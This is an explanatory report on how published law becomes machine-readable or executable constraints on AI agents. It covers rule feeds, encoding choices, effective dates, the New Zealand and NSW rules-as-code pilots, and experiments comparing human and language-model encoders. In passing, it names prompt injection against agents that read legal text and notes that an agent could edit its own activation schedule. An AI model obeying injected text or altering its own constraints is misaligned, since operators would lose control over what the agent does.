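# Who may change an AI agent's constraints when rules arrive as live machine-readable feeds

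## How a published rule becomes a constraint on an agent

A software agent is a program that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Companies and public bodies use agents to move money, answer customers and file forms. An agent's operator is the organisation that deploys it and answers for its use. Operators limit their agents with constraints, which are conditions that the agent's software or instructions make it observe, such as a spending cap or a duty to report large transfers. Many constraints come from law, and law changes. To keep up, an operator can have staff read each amendment and reprogram the agent by hand, or it can connect the agent to a rule feed, a channel from which software automatically fetches new or amended rules.

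With a feed, a rule change can govern what the agent does before anyone at the operator has read it. Those who write the rule, those who turn it into code and those who run the feed then hold part of the power to change the agent, even though they are outside the operator. Most software that takes its rules this way today is much simpler than an agent built on a language model. Internet providers load blocklists, and sellers load tax rate files. Their experience applies only partly to language-model agents, because a conventional program executes a rule that somebody has already interpreted, while a language model may have to interpret the text itself.

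### Seven steps from enactment to action

A rule goes through seven steps on its way to an agent: somebody makes it, publishes it, encodes it, distributes it, verifies it, activates it and applies it to a case. One body may perform several steps. A tax authority, for example, can set a rate, publish it, encode it and run the feed.

The power to make a rule belongs to a legislature or to an agency that a legislature has authorized. Either can change every agent subject to the rule at once, on a day it chooses. In the United States, the general rules of federal agencies are collected in the Code of Federal Regulations, whose online version is the eCFR. The eCFR's *§ 21.30 General* requires each document that amends the Code to state clearly when its contents take effect.

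Publication gives a rule its official text, which courts treat as the law, but software often fetches a copy instead. The printed Code of Federal Regulations is an official edition, while the eCFR is an editorial compilation. The eCFR's *What is the legal status of this publication?* advises legal researchers to check their results against official sources. The Office of the Federal Register, which edits the eCFR, has no authority over the agencies' programmes, but its editing errors could change what a connected agent does. The eCFR's public corrections page gives the dates when each error occurred and was corrected. Between those dates, an agent that relied on the eCFR could be following a rule that no agency had made.

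Encoding turns the rule's text into code, which makes the rule machine-executable rather than only machine-readable. A machine-readable rule is text structured so that software can find, cite and compare its provisions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Akoma Ntoso, a standard format for marking up legal documents. Software can use an Akoma Ntoso file to locate section 12(3), but cannot calculate from the markup what a taxpayer owes. A machine-executable rule is code that returns a result when given the facts. OpenFisca, an open-source rules engine, has an interface that works this way. Rules as code is the practice of publishing official rules in executable form alongside the legal text.

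Whoever encodes a rule has to choose between its possible meanings, and two careful encoders can choose differently. The encoder may be the agency, a software vendor or the operator's own engineers, and the agent follows the meaning they choose. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) treats the natural-language text as authoritative and the code as a supporting artefact, and suggests that the agency responsible for each field could maintain the definitive encoding. It also notes that few public repositories of reusable executable rules exist. An operator that wants code for a rule must therefore usually buy it or write it. Some tools make the encoder's choices easier to inspect. Catala, a language in which the French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law, places the code next to the passage of statute it implements, so a lawyer can check one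 against the other.

When an agent receives rules through a feed, the feed's operator can alter the agent's behaviour without changing the rules, by leaving out an amendment, sending it late or cutting the connection. Official registers openly reserve some of this power. *Data share and reuse*, from Australia's Federal Register of Legislation, warns that automated processes may block users without notice if they place a large load on the site. The *API terms of use* from New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office let the office change or withdraw its interface at any time, and make users responsible for what they do with the data. An agent that loses its feed may keep following the last rules it received unless the agent's operator has planned for an interruption.

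The next step is verification. Software can check who issued a file and whether anyone has altered it since, usually with a cryptographic signature, but a valid signature is not evidence that the encoding is correct. The operator can add its own tests, or deliberative review, in which people examine a change and can object before it takes effect. Verification is the operator's main opportunity to refuse a change. If its software accepts every authentic file, whoever controls the signing key in practice makes that decision instead.

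Activation is when a received rule starts to govern what the software does, which may be some time after the rule arrives. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10* notes that most final rules take effect 30 days after publication, so an agent may hold a rule for a month before it should use it. The operator normally sets the activation schedule, but an agent with permission to edit its own configuration could set it too.

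Last, the agent applies the rule to a case. It has to decide which facts count, such as whether a customer is resident or whether two transfers belong together. Those decisions can widen or narrow a constraint even when the rule has been encoded perfectly. A language-model agent may combine encoding with this step by reading the legal text afresh each time. This also exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone places text in the material the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

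### The two dates

Law usually governs events that happen while it is in force. A payment made in February stays under February's rule even if the agent examines it in April. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) calls this the principle of non-retroactivity and notes exceptions, such as newer provisions that fill gaps in the earlier law. Amending acts can also contain transitional provisions, which keep an earlier legal position for a stated time after an amendment (*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, 2026). Software that stores only today's text cannot apply these rules. *NitiBench+* (2026) compared the statutes cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the text current on 1 September 2026, and in 50.7 per cent of the decisions the cited law had changed since the ruling.

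A dated archive solves only part of the problem, because records can change after the event, as when a publisher corrects a misprint or an amendment applies retroactively. Anyone reviewing an old decision then needs to know what the record contained when the agent decided. Database engineers distinguish between valid time, when a fact holds, and transaction time, when the system recorded it. De Martim (2026) argues in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* that legal retrieval must keep the two separate.

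*Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) turns the idea into a query function with two optional inputs, the date of validity and the date of the observer's knowledge. Let V(t, k) be the version of a rule that was valid on date t according to the records available on date k. If an agent decides on day d about a payment made on day t, it should use V(t, d), given what it could know. V(t, today) is the version that the law now treats as having applied. If the two differ, the agent may have worked as designed and still have produced a legally wrong result. The function can also return several valid versions at once, such as a statutory text and an administrative overlay, and an encoder or an operator then has to decide which one controls.

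Valid time can mean either the period when a rule is in force or the period when it applies. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) gives the example of a tax statute that is in force in October but applies only to taxable events from the following January. An agent that treats "in force" as "apply now" would start collecting the tax three months early.

### What official registers offer in 2026

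Several governments now let software retrieve the law as it stood on a given date. Australia's interface does this for Commonwealth legislation, free and without an access key. Its archive holds every point-in-time version of Acts from 2013 and some compilations from 1973, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *About this website*. The US eCFR also needs no key, and its point-in-time record starts in January 2017, according to its *Reader Aids*. New Zealand offers a trial "version 0" that requires a key and allows 10,000 requests a day by default. It lists each dated version of an Act and links to the text in several formats. Singapore's online statutes include past versions, but Blycha and colleagues found no published interface for software.

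All of these interfaces supply text. None of them tells an agent what to do with a payment, so the encoding step remains.

Their dates can also mislead software about when a rule takes effect. According to eCFR guidance, amendments typically appear about two business days after they take effect. Until then, the site shows links to upcoming amendments, which the agency may still correct, delay or withdraw. The eCFR can also show text too early. If part of a new regulation takes effect later than the text around it, the editors may put all of it into the current Code and add a note at the end of the section. A program that ignores the note will activate that part too soon. The eCFR leaves out temporary rules that last less than a year, and it does not link to most interpretive rules or to documents that change only a compliance date. If the New Zealand Legislation service has no commencement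 date for an agency's regulation, it uses the date on which it collected the record and marks the identifier with a tilde, so software that ignores the tilde would treat the collection date as the commencement date.

Official registers provide machine-readable notice of changes less often than machine-readable text. Blycha and colleagues report that most registers give no such notice as amendments are made. The US service govinfo comes closer than most because its interface lists documents added or updated since a chosen date. The eCFR sends email alerts, which suit people better than programs. New Zealand developers had long used the old legislation site's web feeds as a makeshift interface, and New Zealand Legislation now encourages them, on its *Developer API* page, to move to the new API. An agent connected to official law therefore mostly has to poll a register and compare versions.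 A commercial supplier could do this instead, and would then decide which changes are worth sending.

The United Kingdom is preparing legal data from The National Archives for use by AI systems, initially so that small firms can get affordable legal guidance. The government's progress update *National Data Library* (2026) announced the exploratory project in January 2026, and the first phase ended in April. Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) reported that the data was already close to ready and that a trial phase would follow. At a hackathon for 40 lawyers, policymakers, data scientists and engineers, the team tested the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data. Early evidence indicated a significant improvement in AI outputs, though the post gives no figures. The service now sees its largest opportunity in checking whether such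 outputs are trustworthy. Improving answers to legal questions is still some way from automatically changing what an agent may do, but the same connection could be used for both.

### Who settles an ambiguous rule

In ordinary law, the agency that administers a rule interprets it first, and people generally act on that interpretation, but courts have the last word if someone sues. The US Supreme Court reaffirmed this for federal statutes on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. It voted six to two to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine, which for forty years had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administers, and held that judges must exercise their own independent judgment (SCOTUSblog, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*). As Barczewski (2024) points out in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency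 Interpretations*, the decision directs courts and does not legally bind agencies, so agencies still interpret statutes before a court rules.

How often courts uphold agencies' readings of statutes is in dispute. Craig (2025) found that lower federal courts invalidated new agency rules almost 84 per cent of the time, though many of those rules would have been vulnerable anyway. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reports that an attorney at the Justice Department, which defends agencies in court, said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agency readings of ambiguous statutes. The two statements cover different sets of cases, so both can be true.

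Any encoding of a rule, even an agency's own, is therefore provisional, because a ruling can make it wrong without changing the rule's text. De Martim traces a Brazilian example in which the constitutional clause on the presumption of innocence has kept the same wording since 1988, yet binding decisions in 2009, 2016 and 2019 each reversed the position on whether a convicted person could be imprisoned before the final appeal. A feed that reported only amendments would have shown none of these changes.

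### A payments agent and an undefined word

Suppose a bank's payments agent must report every transfer above 10,000 to a regulator. On 20 February the regulator publishes an amendment that lowers the threshold to 5,000 for "related payments" from 1 March, but does not define "related". A customer then sends three payments of 2,000 in one day, two to one supplier and one to another.

The agent reports nothing under the old rule, but under the new one the result depends on how the encoder interpreted "related" and whether the agent waited until 1 March.

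| Meaning of "related" in the code | Payments on 25 February, agent waits for 1 March | Payments on 25 February, agent activates on receipt | Payments on 2 March, amendment active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sender, same day | No report | Reports 6,000, with no legal duty to do so | Reports 6,000 |
| Same sender and recipient, same day | No report | No report: the largest total is 4,000 | No report |
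| Payments towards the same debt | No report | Depends on a fact that the payment data may lack | Depends on a fact that the payment data may lack |

Each of these encodings adds the related payments together before comparing them with 5,000. Comparing each payment separately would leave this customer unreported, along with anyone else who split a large sum into small enough payments. The encoder, not the regulator, chose each of these results, perhaps in a single line of code.

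The harm from early activation is easy to miss. Under the same-day meaning, the bank sends the regulator a customer's details on 25 February without a duty to do so. If the regulator withdraws the amendment on 27 February, the agent will have enforced a rule that never became law. Under the same-recipient meaning, the agent activates the amendment just as early, but these payments produce the same outcome as before, so a test that used them would miss the fault. Late activation is also a problem. If the bank relies on a copy that runs two business days behind, the agent may still be using the 10,000 threshold on 2 March.

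Suppose finally that the bank chose the same-day meaning and its agent reported the 2 March payments. On 10 April, a court rules that "related" has meant "to the same recipient" since 1 March. The records of 2 March show that the agent's report followed the bank's reading of the rule, but the records of 10 April show that the bank never had a duty to report. The bank needs both dates in its log to explain the report. It also needs the version number of the encoding, because the text of the amendment is the same on both dates.

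## Coded legislation in New Zealand and New South Wales

If a government publishes only the text of a law, an operator or its supplier decides how an agent interprets an undefined word. A government can decide this itself by publishing code with the text. New Zealand began experimenting with this in 2018, and New South Wales published its first coded regulation in 2020. The New Zealand code calculated a rebate on local property tax, and the New South Wales code showed charities whether they needed permission to run a bingo session. Neither pilot involved an agent that acts on its own.

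### New Zealand's Better Rules, 2018

In late January 2018, New Zealand's Service Innovation Lab, a government team that redesigns public services, gathered a group for three weeks to test whether people could write a law and its code at the same time. The New Zealand Government's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018) lists nine core members. Inland Revenue, the tax department, sent three business-rules specialists, a service designer and a legislative drafter. The Parliamentary Counsel Office sent a second drafter, the business ministry sent a policy analyst and a strategic adviser, and a private company lent a software developer.

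The group chose two Acts known to be hard to administer. The Rates Rebate Act 1973 gives low-income homeowners up to NZ$620 a year off their rates, the local property tax. The Holidays Act guarantees employees four weeks of paid leave a year, but it is based on a forty-hour week from Monday to Friday. This makes it hard for employers and payroll software to calculate what someone on irregular shifts is owed.

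Two teams each took one Act and drew diagrams before writing any code. A concept model showed the things the Act deals with, such as "ratepayer" and "application", and how they relate. A decision model then set out each question an official has to answer and the facts needed to do so. Each team revised its models as it refined the rules or came to understand them better. From these models, the teams wrote three versions of each rule side by side: legislative text, structured English known as pseudocode, and software code.

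The rates team redrafted three sections of its Act in this way and published the results. The holidays team had moved on to a speculative redesign of annual leave, and the group thought it inappropriate to publish that draft or its code. The group was using both Acts as test material and did not propose amending either.

The text and code in the group's own published example give different results, although the group concluded that working from common models had kept the two aligned and eliminated translation errors. The draft text, which has no brackets, gives the subsidy as income minus a base rate of 15,000 dollars, divided by the number of dependants, times 10 per cent, times the rates paid. The code subtracts the base rate from income, then divides the result by the other three amounts multiplied together. For a household with an income of 20,000 dollars, two dependants and rates of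 2,000 dollars, the code returns 12.50 dollars. The text gives 500,000 dollars if read from left to right, and minus 1,480,000 dollars under the usual order of operations.

The code also treats a household without dependants as having one dependant, which avoids dividing by zero. The draft text doesn't provide for such households, so the developer in effect made a rule for them. For residents of retirement villages, the printed code sets "has a residential unit" to false immediately before checking whether it is true, so no resident could qualify.

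These faults harmed nobody. The group called its software a very simplistic proof of concept and had deliberately simplified the Act's formula. But the rates team had built shared models first, and its versions still differed at the last step. Running a few worked examples through both the text and the code would have exposed all of these problems.

Officials later applied the method to a planning tool that shows parents what financial help they can get, and to a rebate calculator for ratepayers on low incomes, according to *Cracking the code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Three services built around life events later used a reusable component for coded legislation, according to Service Innovation Lab's *Legislation as Code*. In March 2019 another mixed team began a six-week experiment on accident compensation,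 recorded in Service Innovation Lab's *ACC Better Rules Collaboration* (2019). The business ministry set up its own Better Rules work stream and hosted an online forum for officials, academics and businesses from September 2018 to June 2020. The discussions are preserved in MBIE's *Archived Loomio Forum Discussions*.

The 2018 group listed "programmatic subscription to rule changes" among the benefits of coded law, meaning that software would receive automatic notice when a rule changed. Such a subscription would be a rule feed, but the group's experiment ended with a Python notebook.

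### Finding gaps while the draft can still change

Coding a rule forces someone to say what happens in every case, including cases the drafter overlooked. The New Zealand group found that Parliament had merged the eligibility test in the Rates Rebate Act with the calculation of the rebate. Every ratepayer is therefore eligible, but most are entitled to nothing. A person reading the Act may not notice or care, but a developer building an application form has to decide whether to tell a ratepayer who is entitled to nothing "yes" or "no".

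The group therefore advised drafters to separate factual conditions, such as age, from conditions that need legal judgement, such as reasonableness. It also advised them to place uncertain conditions as late in the decision as possible, so that software can settle the others before a person has to step in.

Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, has gone furthest in bringing coded legislation into a drafting office. The Jersey Legislative Drafting Office's *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026) describes a free web tool for checking the logic of a draft. The drafter rewrites a provision as a legal effect followed by its conditions, and a small program converts this into L4, a programming language for law. The tool draws the conditions as a map. The drafter or a policy officer then marks each condition as met or not met and sees whether the legal effect follows. They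 can try several sets of facts to check whether the draft does what the policy requires before the legislature votes on it. The tool runs on a public site and drafts are confidential, so an office would need a private copy to use it on live bills.

Someone who codes a finished law will find many of the same gaps but cannot amend the statute to close them. If the statute does not define "week", the encoder can only choose a meaning or make the software stop and ask a person. The New Zealand group found it difficult to produce executable rules from legislation that had not been drafted for that purpose.

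Drafting in parallel would therefore shift some power from encoders back to the body that makes the rule. In the payments example, a regulator trying to code its own amendment would have had to decide what "related" meant before publishing it. But the method helps only with new and amended law, and most of the law that agents must follow is already in force. The Computer-Readable Legislation Project observes that many people now working on rules as code are mainly looking for efficient ways to code existing statutes.

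### The New South Wales gaming regulation

New South Wales chose a short, prescriptive set of rules to encode. The NSW Government's *Community Gaming Regulation 2020* (2020) sets out which lotteries, bingo sessions and similar games charities and businesses may run, which games need an official authority, and what rules apply to prizes and records. The Transformation Unit of the state's Department of Customer Service encoded the regulation by hand in OpenFisca. The legislation site dates the text from 26 June 2020, and the trade press reported the launch of the coded version in early October.

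The department published the code alongside the regulation and offered it through an interface that other software could query. It also built a questionnaire for the website of NSW Fair Trading, the consumer regulator. A charity that answers the questions learns whether the regulation permits its game and whether it needs an authority. Digital NSW's *An Australian first* predicts that organisations running several hundred games a year will save on compliance costs, but gives no figures for how many people or systems used either service.

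The NSW Department of Customer Service's slides describe the work as "testing our interpretation of the rules". One sample test in the department's *Rules as Code* concerns a charity bingo session that takes $4,000, spends $100 on expenses, offers prizes worth $2,000 and passes $3,900 to the charity. The expected result is that the session meets the criteria and needs no authority. Such a test can show that the code matches the department's interpretation, but not that a court would agree with it.

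Andrew Mowbray of the Australasian Legal Information Institute, a free legal publisher, finished a separate encoding within days of the launch. *Community Gaming Regulation 2020 (NSW)* (Mowbray, 2020) includes an amount for the combined cost of prizes and expenses, while the department's sample test lists the two separately. The two encodings may still give the same answers. Experiments on other rules have measured how often separate encoders disagree.

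The launch publicity promised a form of rule feed. According to iTnews' *NSW govt makes its first regulation machine-readable*, businesses would be able to embed the rules directly in their own systems and automate future changes. Bushell-Embling (2020), in *NSW introduces digital rules engine*, describes a platform designed for "automatic adoption of future rule changes". With such a feed, the department's encoders could change what a charity's software allows by updating the code when the minister amended the regulation, or by revising their own interpretation while the text stayed the same. The charity's software would receive both as new code, and nothing in the publicity suggests that it could accept one and refuse the other.

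This promise went largely untested because the regulation did not change for more than four years. On 25 November 2024 the NSW Government legislation site still showed the June 2020 version as current, and listed two Acts from 2022 that would amend the regulation but had not yet commenced. The regulation was also due to lapse on 1 September 2025 unless the government acted. A vendor's guide, Plexus' *NSW trade promotion guide 2026*, still lists it among the current rules, which is weak evidence that it remained in force. Automatic expiry is a hazard for connected software because a rule can stop being law without anyone publishing an amendment.

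### Should the code be law?

Advocates disagree about what legal force published code should have. According to the Computer-Readable Legislation Project, a minority would make the code the official source of the law and generate the English text from it. Most want the legislature to keep enacting text and would give the code no more force than an explanatory leaflet from the government.

Mohun and Roberts argue that the government should write an official coded version of legislation and publish it with the text. Their main reason is that every bank, payroll company and benefits office that automates a rule already has to interpret and encode it, usually in private and at its own expense. The results can differ between systems, and the people affected can rarely inspect them. One public version would save the repeated work, and anyone could examine it and point out mistakes.

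Mohun and Roberts also report McIntyre's fear that coded legislation would weaken the courts. Judges adapt the meaning of a statute as values and circumstances change. If machines apply the statute as code, McIntyre argues, the programmer's values replace the judge's and the law becomes biased towards past choices. Mohun and Roberts reply that official code is not meant to replace judges, and that programmers are already making these choices inside private systems.

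The reply is right about who interprets rules today, but it does not address scale. When a hundred vendors each encode a rule, one vendor's misreading affects only its own customers, and a disagreement between vendors may expose the error. If they all load the same official code, a mistake affects every vendor's customers, and there is no other version to compare it with. People may also be less willing to challenge an official reading.

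Mohun and Roberts leave open whether the government would be liable if a business complied with official code that turned out to be wrong. An operator needs an answer before it lets such code control an agent. One possible answer is reliance protection, a legal promise that someone who followed official data or advice will not be penalised if it was wrong. Without it, the operator bears the penalty for the government's mistake, even though the government's code determined what the agent did.

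In a 2021 report called "Legislation as Code", three New Zealand researchers, Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, opposed giving code the force of law. New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021) summarises their argument that enacting code would undermine the judiciary's role and the separation of powers, and give the executive too much power. They accept that coded models of the law are useful for delivering services and helping people understand their rights, but say the code must stay subordinate to the written law. They would also redraft the Resource Management Act, New Zealand's main planning statute, using the Better Rules method.

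They applied the same reasoning to a bill for a compulsory national internet filter. In their view, the bill left government agencies too free to dictate how the filter would work, and nobody had yet written the review and appeal procedures. They also urged Parliament to specify how to judge whether an automated decision system is "reasonably reliable", and to include in that test whether the system interprets the law soundly.

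People who want code to be the law can argue that two versions of a rule may come to differ, as they did within three weeks in the rates example, while a single source cannot contradict itself. A serious drawback is that most legislators would be voting on something they could not read. The OECD has since moved closer to the New Zealand researchers' position. Its *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026), opened in July, proposes that states authorise executable versions of the law and share them as public infrastructure. It keeps the legal text as the binding source and would leave discretionary and interpretive elements visible instead of turning them into fixed rules.

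The code's subordinate status matters most when someone compares the code with the legislative text, for instance in an appeal. An agent reports the payment or refuses the application based on the value the code returns, without making this comparison. A court may correct the result months later or never. For the operator, the practical effect of official code therefore depends less on its formal status than on whether people can examine a new version before activation and override it afterwards.

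Jersey's drafters would divide the work into layers so that they don't have to choose a single authoritative encoding. Their office would publish only the structure of conditions and effects, staying as close as possible to the words of the law. The responsible department would add its view of what the words mean, and a regulator would add its guidance. A bank would then build its own software on top that includes its business rules. Each layer rests on more assumptions than the one below it, and the drafters expect each to be more open to challenge in court than the last.

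The arrangement would let an operator see whose interpretation its agent is following, but the lowest layer, the drafting office's version, is deliberately incomplete. A statute may say that anyone who does a certain act commits an offence, without mentioning that young children cannot commit offences or that duress is a defence. Those rules come from elsewhere in the law. An agent that used only the drafting office's version would treat a child who did the act, or a person who did it under threat, as an offender.

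Volunteers can also add competing versions. Digital Aotearoa, a New Zealand civic group, keeps a community repository of coded law so that people can understand their rights and test the government's decisions. The code has no official standing, so no one has to obey it, but someone who doubts a benefits decision can check the decision against it.

### Where the practice stands in 2026

Australia's federal government has moved from trials to a working service. Salsa Digital's *GovCMS Rules-as-Code Proof-of-Concept Whitepaper* (2022) describes a proof of concept on COVID vaccination rules commissioned by GovCMS, the Department of Finance's web platform for government agencies. A larger trial followed in 2024 and 2025. According to GovCMS's *Rules as Code (RaC)*, 13 agencies developed 16 prototypes in 18 months. GovCMS's *RaC Customer Success Story* explains that the first prototype calculated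 what parliamentary staff are owed when their member retires or loses a seat.

The teams wrote each rule in plain English, turned it into a sequence of questions and then coded it in OpenFisca. According to GovCMS's *Turning policy in to logic*, the work often exposed gaps and ambiguities in the policy. The New Zealand group found the same, but an agency coding its own internal policy can fix the wording without going to Parliament.

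The production service opened on 27 August 2026 (The Drop Times, *GovCMS Makes Rules as Code Available in Production*, 2026). Its first live rule set contains GovCMS's own criteria for whether an agency may join the platform, so a mistake would inconvenience an agency but could hardly harm the public. GovCMS describes the rules as simple in scope and has published them for inspection and reuse.

Dedicated funding for Jersey's project ended in mid-2025, but the drafting office continues it as part of its ordinary work, with help from volunteers. Jersey has also opened an interface that lets AI developers fetch its legislation, but it supplies text for chatbots to read, not executable rules.

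The Austrian project *Law as Code* (2025) aims to lay the technical foundations for executing laws in public administration. The OECD also lists initiatives in France, Germany and the Netherlands. Catala, the language used for parts of the French tax code, lets an encoder write a general rule and its exceptions separately, much as a statute does. Its side-by-side layout helps an encoder find what an amendment affects, but someone still has to notice the amendment, interpret it and release a new version.

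OpenFisca has spread well beyond these pilots. The programme for its 2026 conference includes speakers on work in France, Tunisia, Senegal, Paraguay, Canada, Japan and New Zealand, among other places.

These programmes report how many countries, agencies and prototypes they involve, but none reports how many coded rules it has kept correct through an amendment, which would be better evidence of whether an agent could depend on them. Tax and social security departments have run their calculations on software for decades and must update it whenever rates change, but mainly for their own use. Among the projects that publish code for others, the New South Wales platform came closest to a live feed, with a public interface and a promise of automatic updates, but the regulation it coded then went unamended for years.

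GovCMS has built a smaller version of the same mechanism. Agencies can update a coded rule separately from the website that uses it, keep a record of versions and set the dates when each one applies. Anyone permitted to edit the rules can therefore change the website's answers without changing the site itself. Because each version has a start date, the editor can publish a new rule early enough for others to examine it before it applies.

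## Experiments in turning the same rule into code

Most rules in the government pilots were encoded only once, so nobody could tell how much of the code depended on who wrote it. Researchers have tested this by giving the same rule to several people, or to several language models, and comparing the results. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers now question coders' long-held view of the work as literal translation. If that view were right, competent encoders would produce equivalent code, and an operator could take an encoding from any competent supplier without changing what its agent does.

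### Three coders and a copyright statute

In late 2020 an Australian team working with Data61, part of the national science agency, ran a two-week experiment with three research assistants who had legal training and had already coded law together. In the first week each assistant had up to seven and a half hours to encode the same four sections of the Copyright Act 1968 without conferring. These sections allow fair dealing with a work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and reporting the news.

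The coders used Turnip, a language with built-in symbols for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. They first defined "atoms", which are mostly statements that can be true or false, and then joined them into if-then rules. To measure how similar two coders' work was, the team divided the number of atoms the coders had in common by the average number each had written, and did the same for rules.

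At the start of the second week the coders spent two hours agreeing on key atoms. They then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers and how someone infringes it. After each week's coding, the team edited the files by hand to standardise capital letters and verb tenses, remove words such as "the", and repair rules that would not run.

| Average similarity between coders | Atoms as written | Atoms after tidying | Rules as written | Rules after tidying |
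|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, no shared terms | 4.27% | 39.62% | 0% | 16.85% |
| Week 2, after agreeing on key terms | 57.64% | 84.86% | 1.01% | 38.72% |

According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, coders diverged unless they first agreed on key terms. This description fits the atoms much better than the rules, which still differed widely between coders even after the meeting.

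The percentages compare only how the code is written. A coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or two and get the same answers, so an operator cannot tell from the low scores how often the three versions would treat a real case differently. The scores are also a weak guide to other teams, because there were only three coders and the sections changed each week.

Some of the differences were legal, however. One coder made "research or study" a single condition, while another separated the two, as an Australian court had done. The Act lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider when judging whether a use is fair. One of the three coders recorded these as ordinary facts instead of obligations, so that version didn't require anyone to consider them.

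### Programmers and lawyers with a bankruptcy statute

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested the answers that finished software gave its users. Between April and December 2021, they gave 15 teams an extract from section 523(a) of the US Bankruptcy Code. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The 25 participants had up to five hours to build a web tool that would take a debtor's answers to questions and predict whether the extract applied.

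The extract lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts for fraud, child support and alimony, and student loans, unless repaying the loans would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt needs its own assessment, so someone who owes both child support and a student loan needs a separate answer for each. This part of the statute should be easy to code.

Escher and colleagues tested all 15 tools with invented debtors who had different combinations of debts. Only two tools gave correct and complete advice. One came from a mixed team and the other from a pair of computer scientists.

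The teams of computer scientists and the mixed teams made different mistakes. Several teams of computer scientists concluded that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. One participant said this didn't seem right but was what the text seemed to mean. Others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. The law students made no such mistakes when they discussed the statute, but the code often didn't reflect what they knew. They drew up outlines or flowcharts that left out what should happen when a debtor had several debts, and their partners guessed. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the tool.

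The mixed team that succeeded kept returning to the statute and discussed court decisions. Its law student also learned enough about the program to write the final instructions as pseudocode.

Participants did not notice their errors. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students were willing to put their tool on a public advice website. Fifteen of the computer scientists would also have let court clerks record the tool's output as the official result of a case, but none of the law students would.

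The participants were students or recent graduates working for an afternoon, so their teams were more like a hackathon or a small charity than a tax software company with decades of experience. Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to well-funded commercial teams, and the failure rate of 13 in 15 is weak evidence about how such teams would do. The study does undermine the common advice to put a lawyer on the team, at least where the lawyer hands over a specification and never checks the code against it.

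### From GPT-4o to the models of 2026

Language models can encode a rule in minutes, which makes it practical to encode every amendment as it arrives, but early results were mixed. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (Kennan, Garcia Guevara and Goodman) reports four experiments that a Georgetown University team ran between June 2024 and February 2025. The team used rules from seven US states for SNAP, which helps people buy food, and Medicaid, which provides health cover to people on low incomes.

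The team first asked ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o about eligibility. It then asked a model to summarise official policy documents, extract rules such as income limits, and finally write eligibility code. Two people scored the answers in the first experiment from 1 to 5, and the Digital Government Hub has published the averages. Answers scored 2.0 for completeness when the team asked for all of a programme's conditions at once, compared with 3.1 when it asked about a single condition. Answers to questions about a specific income scored lowest for current, state-specific information, at 3.8. The team concluded that models could help to write code, especially with simple policies and detailed prompts, but that complex policies still required outside knowledge and human review. Newer models have long since replaced the ones the team used.

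Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, automated the whole process of turning a policy document into rules. Their pipeline splits the policy into paragraphs and picks out sentences that seem to contain duties. A language model then fills in a fixed form for each rule, with fields for who must act, the conditions, the exceptions, and the evidence that would show compliance. Further model calls criticise and repair the form. Optional logical checks look for rules that require and forbid the same thing, and a last step merges duplicates.

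The researchers ran the pipeline on parts of the EU's AI Act, a US risk management framework, the US health privacy rule HIPAA, and a Microsoft standard, and compared the output with rules that people had extracted. The pipeline produced a rule for 55 per cent of the AI Act passages in which people had found one, and for 76 per cent of those in HIPAA. The contents of the rules matched less well, with average similarity across the fields ranging from 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's summary describes the rules as close to strong human baselines, which fits how well the pipeline found rules better than it fits their contents.

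Some of this gap reflects disagreement among the people who prepared the comparison, rather than errors by the model. They agreed well on whether a passage contained a rule, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They agreed less on whom the rule applied to, scoring 0.63 on a similar scale. The pipeline's recurrent errors include dropping qualifiers and mixing up "may", "should" and "shall", which can turn a permission into a duty.

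Datla and colleagues also built three of the HIPAA rules into an assistant as safeguards. Across 60 prompts, the share of answers that broke a rule fell from 34 to 5 per cent. Another model judged those answers against the extracted rules rather than HIPAA itself, so the experiment is good evidence that an agent can follow an encoding, but it doesn't test whether the encoding is correct.

By November 2026 models could encode a much harder rule. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Jinhyung Bae asked Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B to write Python functions that decide whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise. The answer depends on a statute, a decree, annexes and transitional provisions. Bae compared the functions with a hand-written version of the rule and with the status that listed companies stated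 in their annual reports, covering 10,901 company-years.

When Gemini received exactly the provisions it needed, its functions agreed with Bae's rule in 98.9 per cent of cases and with the companies' statements in 89.0 per cent. Bae's rule agreed with the statements in 89.1 per cent, so on this measure Gemini encoded the law about as well as Bae, who designed the test. Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from missing facts. In a sample of 60 disagreements, about a third pointed to requirements about a company's independence from larger groups, which Bae's rule leaves out. For companies covered by one transitional provision, agreement fell to 92.2 per cent with Bae's rule and 82.2 per cent with the statements. The functions from GPT-OSS 120B agreed much less often with both the rule and the statements.

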